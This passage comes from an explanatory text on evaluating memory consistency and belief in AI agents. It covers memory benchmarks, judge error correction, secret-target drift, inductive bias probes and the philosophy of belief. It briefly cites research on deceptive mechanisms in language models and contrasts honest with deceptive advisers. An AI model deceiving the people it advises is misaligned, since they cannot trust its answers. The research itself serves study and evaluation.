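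Whether 38 percent precision is good enough depends on what is done with the flagged entries. Semnani and colleagues gave CLAIRE to eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. The editors could check each flag and dismiss the false ones. An agent that automatically deleted every flagged entry in the example above would delete 484 consistent entries along with 297 contradictory ones.

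### Comparing a memory store with known facts

Another way to get reliable labels is to choose the facts before writing the documents. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) did this for agent memory in *Beyond Downstream QA*. Their benchmark, FEB-30, contains 30 histories of facts that change. In one, a company runs its database on its own premises, considers two cloud services, chooses one and starts moving its data. Language models turned each stage into an email, a set of meeting notes or a similar document, and three other models checked that the document contained the right claims. People then had to correct the content of 11 percent of the documents, some of which included information from a later stage.

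After each document, a program compares the memory store with the claims it should contain by then. The store score is the average share of those claims that the program finds. The answer score grades the agent's answer to a question asked at the end. In the one type of system tested, the store score averaged 60.6 percent and the answer score 48.8 percent. Within a single history, the two differed by 16.8 points on average. With a pass mark of 50 percent, one score passed and the other failed in about a fifth of the histories. A good answer score is therefore weak evidence that the memory is correct, and a bad one may be due to failed retrieval.

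The system also had to label what each new document did to an existing entry, such as confirming, updating or replacing it. It chose the right label 20.1 percent of the time. In the histories about change over time, only 0.4 percent of the labels were right, yet the system changed the store at 90.6 percent of the points where it should have. Toma and colleagues attribute this kind of mismatch to the system creating new entries when it should update old ones, which can leave both versions in the store. The system also changed the store in 22.2 percent of cases where a document only confirmed an existing entry. Its prompt included the instruction "If in doubt, use 'update'", which may have contributed.

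Partial credit makes the two main scores harder to interpret. The judge model could mark a claim or an answer as "partial", worth 0.5. In 16 of the 30 histories, the answer score was exactly 50 percent in all 11 runs, presumably because the judge marked the answer "partial" every time. The paper also gives a miss rate of 71.4 percent for claims in the store, which fits the store score of 60.6 percent only if the miss rate counts partial matches as misses and the store score counts them as half correct. If so, about two thirds of the expected claims were partial matches. Some of the gap between the store and answer scores may therefore come from how the judge awarded partial credit.

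Checking the store directly can also mislead, because the evaluator may miss a claim that is there. *EvalMem* (2026), which tests seven memory systems, found that an ordinary search missed 29.8 percent of the facts that were present, each of which would have counted as a storage failure. A broader search that also used the original evidence reduced the figure to 4.4 percent. With this search, *EvalMem* attributed more errors to retrieval than to storage. In one question set, retrieval faults affected 22.1 percent of all questions and storage faults 7.7 percent.

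Invented worlds contain only the changes and conflicts that their designers thought of, expressed in documents written to convey them. Better searching cannot remove this limitation. FEB-30 reduces it in its hardest histories by inserting the claims into real documents on unrelated subjects, but an agent's users may still be much vaguer.

### Errors by judges and in answer keys

When a language model grades answers, its errors affect the result. Studies of memory systems usually compare the model's grades with people's on a small sample. In *A-TMA* (2026), a person and a model agreed on 80 percent of 100 outputs when they could choose "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and on 93 percent when the first two counted as one category. Most of the disagreements were over where to draw the lines for partial credit. *REMem* (2026) also reports 93 percent agreement on 100 answers. In five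 of the seven disagreements, the model accepted a wrong answer.

The answer key can also be wrong. Three annotators working on *LazyMem* (2026) found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 questions from LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark for memory in long conversations. In *We audited LoCoMo*, the company penfieldlabs (2026) reported a similar error rate, 99 of 1,540 questions, and found that the judge accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers. When about 6 percent of the key is wrong, a difference of a few points between two systems may not show which has the better memory.

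If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The check in the Wikipedia calculation had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flagged 7.8 percent of facts. The formula gives (0.078 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.033, which recovers the true rate of 3.3 percent but does not identify which of the 781 flags are correct.

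The correction works poorly for a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two points in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. Also, if the researchers estimated sensitivity from planted contradictions and natural ones are harder to detect, the estimate will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

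A low count of contradictions gives almost no reassurance if the judge misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about 20 percent of the known kinds of defect. If a judge has a 20 percent chance of catching each of ten contradictions independently, it will miss all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

### What a validation report should state

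A validation report should give the check's coverage, its detection rate and false-alarm rate on the cases it can judge, and its results on natural contradictions. It should give counts as well as percentages, because "100 percent of natural contradictions" can mean two out of two. It should also state how many natural contradictions the check could not judge, and who decided that the natural cases were contradictions.

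For example, a report on a check of the delivery robot's memory might state that the check could judge 400 of 1,000 entries. Where it could judge, it flagged 45 of 50 planted contradictions and 20 of 350 consistent entries. Staff who searched the memory without the check's help found 12 natural contradictions. The check could judge five of these and flagged three. A buyer who saw only the result for planted contradictions would expect the check to catch 90% of contradictions, but it caught three of the 12 natural ones that staff found.

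## What a contradiction shows about an agent's reasoning

Suppose the delivery robot says at ten o'clock that the parcel is in the mail room, and a minute later says it is in the lab, although nobody has moved it. At least one answer is false. But the robot may not have stored two conflicting claims, because other faults can produce the same answers.

### Five explanations of contradictory answers

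| Explanation | In the robot | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Two stored claims conflict | One entry places the parcel in the mail room and another in the lab. | Both claims are there before anyone asks, and deleting one makes the answers settle on the other. |
| No claim is stored | The robot makes up a location each time. | Repeating a question from the same starting point gives a spread of answers, and supplying a location ends the spread. |
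| Separate heuristics | Route planning and question answering use different rules of thumb. | Answers are stable within each task but differ between tasks. |
| Sensitivity to wording | "Where is the parcel?" and "Is the parcel still in the mail room?" bring out different responses. | The same change of wording shifts answers about many unrelated parcels in the same direction. |
| A role | The robot answers as a character who trusts the clerk. | Changing only the character changes answers on many topics at once, in ways that suit the character. |

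More than one explanation of a contradiction can be true of the same agent. A language model that reads two conflicting documents is the closest case to an agent that stores two conflicting claims. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found a direction in a Qwen model's activations that almost perfectly identified which of two conflicting documents the model was answering from (AUC 0.994). When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the direction still tracked the document rather than its position.

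Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied the effect of wording. They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 patients. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient for kidney disease. They did the same for a game with hidden roles and for forecasts of social science experiments. They then tried to explain all 16 answers about a case by one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed

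logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), β is positive, and α and β depend on the question. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers ranked cases correctly on the other questions about 80 to 95 percent of the time.

Weaker models applied different thresholds to equivalent questions, and often needed a higher z to act when the decision was framed as a bet. Suppose such a model acts when z is above 0.3 if the prompt gives the penalty for each error, but only when z is above 0.5 if the same decision is framed as a bet. At z = 0.4, it acts on the first prompt but not on the second. These decisions contradict each other even though both come from the same estimate, so deleting a stored claim would not fix the contradiction.

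A model can also give a false answer when its network contains more accurate information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in games with hidden information, probes usually recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models stated them. Playing a role would explain this mismatch, but so would a faulty step between the internal estimate and the answer.

### A secret target that changes

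*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep a choice they never state. One model received a list of ten numbers, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model that was trying to guess it. In another version, the list contained ten named things, such as animals.

After each turn, the researchers copied the dialogue into a separate branch and asked for the position of the secret target on the list. The main dialogue continued without this question, so one probe could not influence the next. The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changed, divided by the number of turns. Where a model's probabilities were available, the researchers also measured how much its distribution over the ten candidates changed between turns, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

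D(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) = Σₑ Pₜ(e) ln [Pₜ(e) ÷ Pₜ₋₁(e)]

If a model assigns 90 percent to one candidate and 10 percent to another, then swaps the probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. If the probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, the divergence is below 0.001, although the top candidate changes in both cases.

Each cell in the table gives the figure for numbers first, then the figure for named things. The last column gives the percentage of dialogues in which a judge model found contradictory yes-or-no answers.

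| Model | Drift rate (%) | KL divergence | Contradictory answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 / 22.6 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0 / 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 0.99 / 0.17 | 42.9 / 0 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.6 / 11.1 | – | 0 / 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5 / 37.7 | 0.62 / 0.09 | 81.0 / 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54.3 / 27.0 | – | 28.6 / 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 12.3 | – | 0 / 2.9 |
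| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.2 / 33.4 | – | 0 / 2.4 |

Most models changed their target at least once in every dialogue. The judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, so a check of the dialogue alone would have missed the drift. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Why drift suggests that nothing was stored

If a model had selected 35 at the start and could retrieve that choice, it would output 35 after every turn. The simpler explanation is that it computes each reply from the text so far. That text includes the list and the earlier answers but no target, so several candidates may fit equally well. The researchers switched off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it, so sampling is not the main cause.

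*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested this explanation more directly. When the prompt contained only an instruction to secretly choose one of ten options, the model's answers to a later question were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent probability. The model could therefore retrieve a choice, but no choice existed in the first case.

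*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that such failures are unavoidable for an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. Suppose 35 and 62 both fit every answer so far, and the next question is whether the number is above 50. The correct answer is "no" if the secret is 35 and "yes" if it is 62. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent will reply in the same way and cannot be correct for both secrets.

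The argument assumes that the same conversation can fit different secrets. An agent without private memory could avoid the problem by always choosing the first item on the list, but the drifting models evidently followed no such rule. Longer reasoning does not necessarily help, because standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, agents could keep a secret consistently once they had private notes that carried over from turn to turn.

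Some of the drift may only reflect near-ties between candidates. With named things, DeepSeek-V3.1's target changed in 37.7 percent of turns, but the average divergence was only 0.09. Even if all of the divergence came from the turns with a change, those turns would average about 0.24, far below the 1.76 of a confident reversal. A model that spreads its probability over several candidates isn't contradicting itself, just as the agent in the four-squares example was right to be undecided. But the model was told to choose one candidate, and it failed to do so.

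Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its distribution close to the one it gave at the first probe. The drift rate fell from 36.8 to 14.0 percent, but the judge still found contradictory answers in every dialogue. After training, the model named its target more consistently but apparently didn't use that target to answer the questions.

### The inductive bias probe

Separate heuristics are harder to detect, because each may work well on the task it developed for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how a trained network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. The method is called an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the network's activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data fit many.

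Suppose an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The method has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of histories with these labels.
3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

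If the network generalises by position, each copy should give the two histories the same label, whatever that label is. Histories that end at different positions should often receive different labels. The researchers measure both:

R-IB = Pr(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − Pr(same prediction | different states)

After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative. The two scores resemble compression precision and distinction recall, and both are needed for the same reason that those two are. But they describe what a network learns next instead of its predictions on the original task.

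On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running state, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its preferred moves were legal 99.9 percent of the time. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not made the network generalise by board.

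The networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal moves. The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

This is compatible with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT. A network may use its internal representation of the board to calculate moves, but not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. Training on the game did help with other new tasks. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 percent.

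### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known use of the method concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

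Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the planets' positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The transformer predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned the network on each. Since the state is continuous here, they compared the network's generalisations with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. The two matched poorly, and the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

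They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For our solar system, it saw the true force at 1 percent of the points and predicted the rest badly. In a larger test they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the network's predicted force magnitudes. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m₁)

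None of the formulas was close to Newton's law, while the same procedure recovered the law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it has a patchwork of heuristics. The poor predictions are strong evidence that it did not use Newton's law to generalise. The differences between the formulas are weaker evidence for a patchwork, because one large, irregular error in the predictions may also make the search return a different formula each time.

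### Training that brings networks closer to the physics

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the network was set up. Sorting coordinates into 7,000 bins removes the information about which bins are close together, so the network has to relearn it. In the original network, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. A network can hardly calculate distances or forces without an accurate map of positions.

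They made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates. They added noise to past positions during training, so that it learned to recover from its own small errors. And they varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's laws need only two, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends on the current position. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse (R²).

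| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network with a short view thus learned to represent forces, and one with a long view learned to represent ellipses. The long view gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A network that fails a test for Newton's world model may therefore have a different model that is also accurate, so the failure alone doesn't show that it has no world model.

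The reply does not settle how well such networks generalise. Liu and colleagues used a simpler world with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The original network, by contrast, had to allow for different masses. Their evidence for the two kinds of model comes from linear probes, which can find information that a network doesn't use. Repeating the inductive bias probe on Liu and colleagues' networks would be the natural next test.

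### When an internal state counts as a belief

To call the robot's two answers contradictory beliefs, we need some idea of what would make an internal state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the claims that we read from the state are mostly true on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** they roughly obey logic or probability, don't change when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
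- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading them works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

A state can meet each standard to varying degrees, and no single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that were over 80 percent accurate on simple facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent after they added sentences with "not". Coherence alone is too weak for the same reason that contrast-consistent search can find the wrong feature.

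Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and researchers edit the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. This test is harder when we don't know the model's aim, because honest and deceptive advisers both do better with true beliefs but act on them differently.

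Under these standards, contradictions are evidence about whether an agent has beliefs at all. If a few of the robot's claims conflict and the rest fit together, we can sensibly say it has some inconsistent beliefs. If its claims about a subject change with every question, it is more accurate to say it has no belief on that subject. The models in the guessing game seem to have no beliefs about their targets.

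Smolin and Wilder treat "belief" as useful if one hidden number predicts many kinds of answers, without requiring any particular internal state. Their results support this for the most capable models. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to examine the models' internals because, in 2024, language models offered little behaviour to study but researchers had full access to their activations. Agents that carry out long tasks provide much more behaviour, so the case for relying on internals alone is now weaker. The two approaches could still lead to different conclusions about an agent whose answers fit one number but come from several unrelated mechanisms.

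### Beliefs that vary with context

Some philosophers hold that beliefs can be fragmented, with different sets of beliefs guiding a person in different situations. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief guided him on some occasions, but he never used all three together. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, but Lewis didn't draw unrelated conclusions from his inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, a robot that believes a parcel is in two places at once can still reason correctly about door A.

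If an agent's beliefs are fragmented, its answers should be consistent within each context but conflict across contexts. The contradiction should also tend to disappear when one question requires both claims. This fits the finding that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about stock returns nearly disappeared when all the questions were in a single request.

Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. Two sessions may therefore contradict each other because the model reasoned differently in each, even though its weights don't make either answer more likely.

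A model's views can also shift as its context grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Beliefs held with the same confidence can differ in how easily they change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well a belief persists alongside a model's other beliefs. In 83.3 percent of model-subject combinations, beliefs with lower scores moved more under repeated challenge than equally probable beliefs with higher scores.

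Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model which tracks truth in a fragmented way has beliefs in some sense, but such a model would fail their uniformity standard because no single internal representation would hold all its beliefs.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, yet both halves can be true at once. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents themselves as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. A solver that checks only whether the two halves can be true together will find no contradiction.

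Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise that Moore's sentences are absurd, and whether they do so by reasoning about the speaker. The models judged whether statements by a person called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences rarely increased acceptance. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which does not require her to believe it, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. The worksheet context raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

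From these results, the models seem to understand assertion and belief. To test this, the researchers gave each model two more tasks. In one, the model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations. In the other, it was given a sentence Robin had said and rated how likely she was to be in each situation. If a model interprets Moore's sentence by reasoning about speakers, the situations it rates as likely should be those in which it would expect a speaker to say the sentence.

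The two sets of ratings matched fully in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Many models predicted that she would call it unsafe and would not say Moore's sentence. Yet when given that sentence, they rated this situation as plausible. Such mismatches were more common with reasoning switched on. The reasoning often mentioned Moore by name, in more than 89 percent of cases for some models.

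Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. The mismatch between the two tasks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

### Consistent answers and sound reasoning

Consistent answers are also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Recall the robot whose installer mixed up the doors, so that its memory records door B as leading to the mail room. It may reason as follows:

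1. The parcel is in the mail room.
2. Door B leads to the mail room.
3. So the robot must go through door B to fetch the parcel.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the robot can pass every consistency check. But the second premise is false, so the robot will still arrive at the lab by mistake, and better logic would make it repeat that mistake more reliably.

Now suppose the memory is entirely correct, but the robot navigates by a habit it learned in training, taking the first door on the left. Every check of the memory passes, and the robot reaches the mail room as long as door A is the first on the left. But its success doesn't depend on the claims we checked. If builders add another door on the left before door A, the robot will take the wrong door even though its memory contains the new layout.

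Even an agent with the right estimate can revise it by the wrong amount when it gets new evidence. If the robot has found door B open on 6 of 8 visits, it should estimate that the door is open 75 percent of the time. The estimate is the same after 48 of 64 visits. But if the door is then closed four times in a row, the first estimate should fall to 6 in 12, or 50 percent, and the second only to 48 in 68, or 71 percent. Checking the estimate only before the new visits can't distinguish these cases.

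*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found errors of this kind in language models. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters weighted a summary of past observations as if it covered a few dozen, whether it reported 8 or 64. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67, but they followed the written count even when it was wrong.

### Linking a contradiction to a decision

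Suppose the robot's memory contains both the original claim and the clerk's false note, and the robot drives to the lab with an empty tray. To test whether the contradiction caused this, we could restore the robot to the moment before it decided, change the entries in its memory, and let it choose again. The first three columns of the table show where it goes with each set of entries.

| Original claim only | Clerk's note only | Both | Interpretation |
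|---|---|---|---|
| mail room | lab | lab | The false note caused the mistake and would have done so without the conflict. |
| mail room | lab | stays where it is | The conflict itself changed the decision. |
| mail room | lab | mail room | The conflict had no effect on this decision. |
| lab | lab | lab | The robot probably used neither entry. |

In the first row, the contradiction helps identify the false note, but it did not send the robot to the lab. Only a result like the one in the second row shows that the contradiction itself affected where the robot went. If chance affects the robot's choices, it should face each set of entries many times. Changing an unrelated entry should not change its destination.

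The same test on a network requires edits to its activations or weights. Researchers would first have to show that both claims were present before the decision, since asking about a claim can create the answer it seems to reveal, as in the guessing game. Editing one claim should then change the decisions that depend on it and not the others. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) comes close to this for questions that name two countries. It changes which country's fact controls the answer, then tests whether the altered state can still produce both answers. The strictest version of the test succeeded for a Qwen model on questions about capitals.

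An edit that reduces errors can also help explain them. By strengthening the taxi network's position signal, Beckmann and colleagues linked many of its contradictions to a cause they could not have found from the routes alone.
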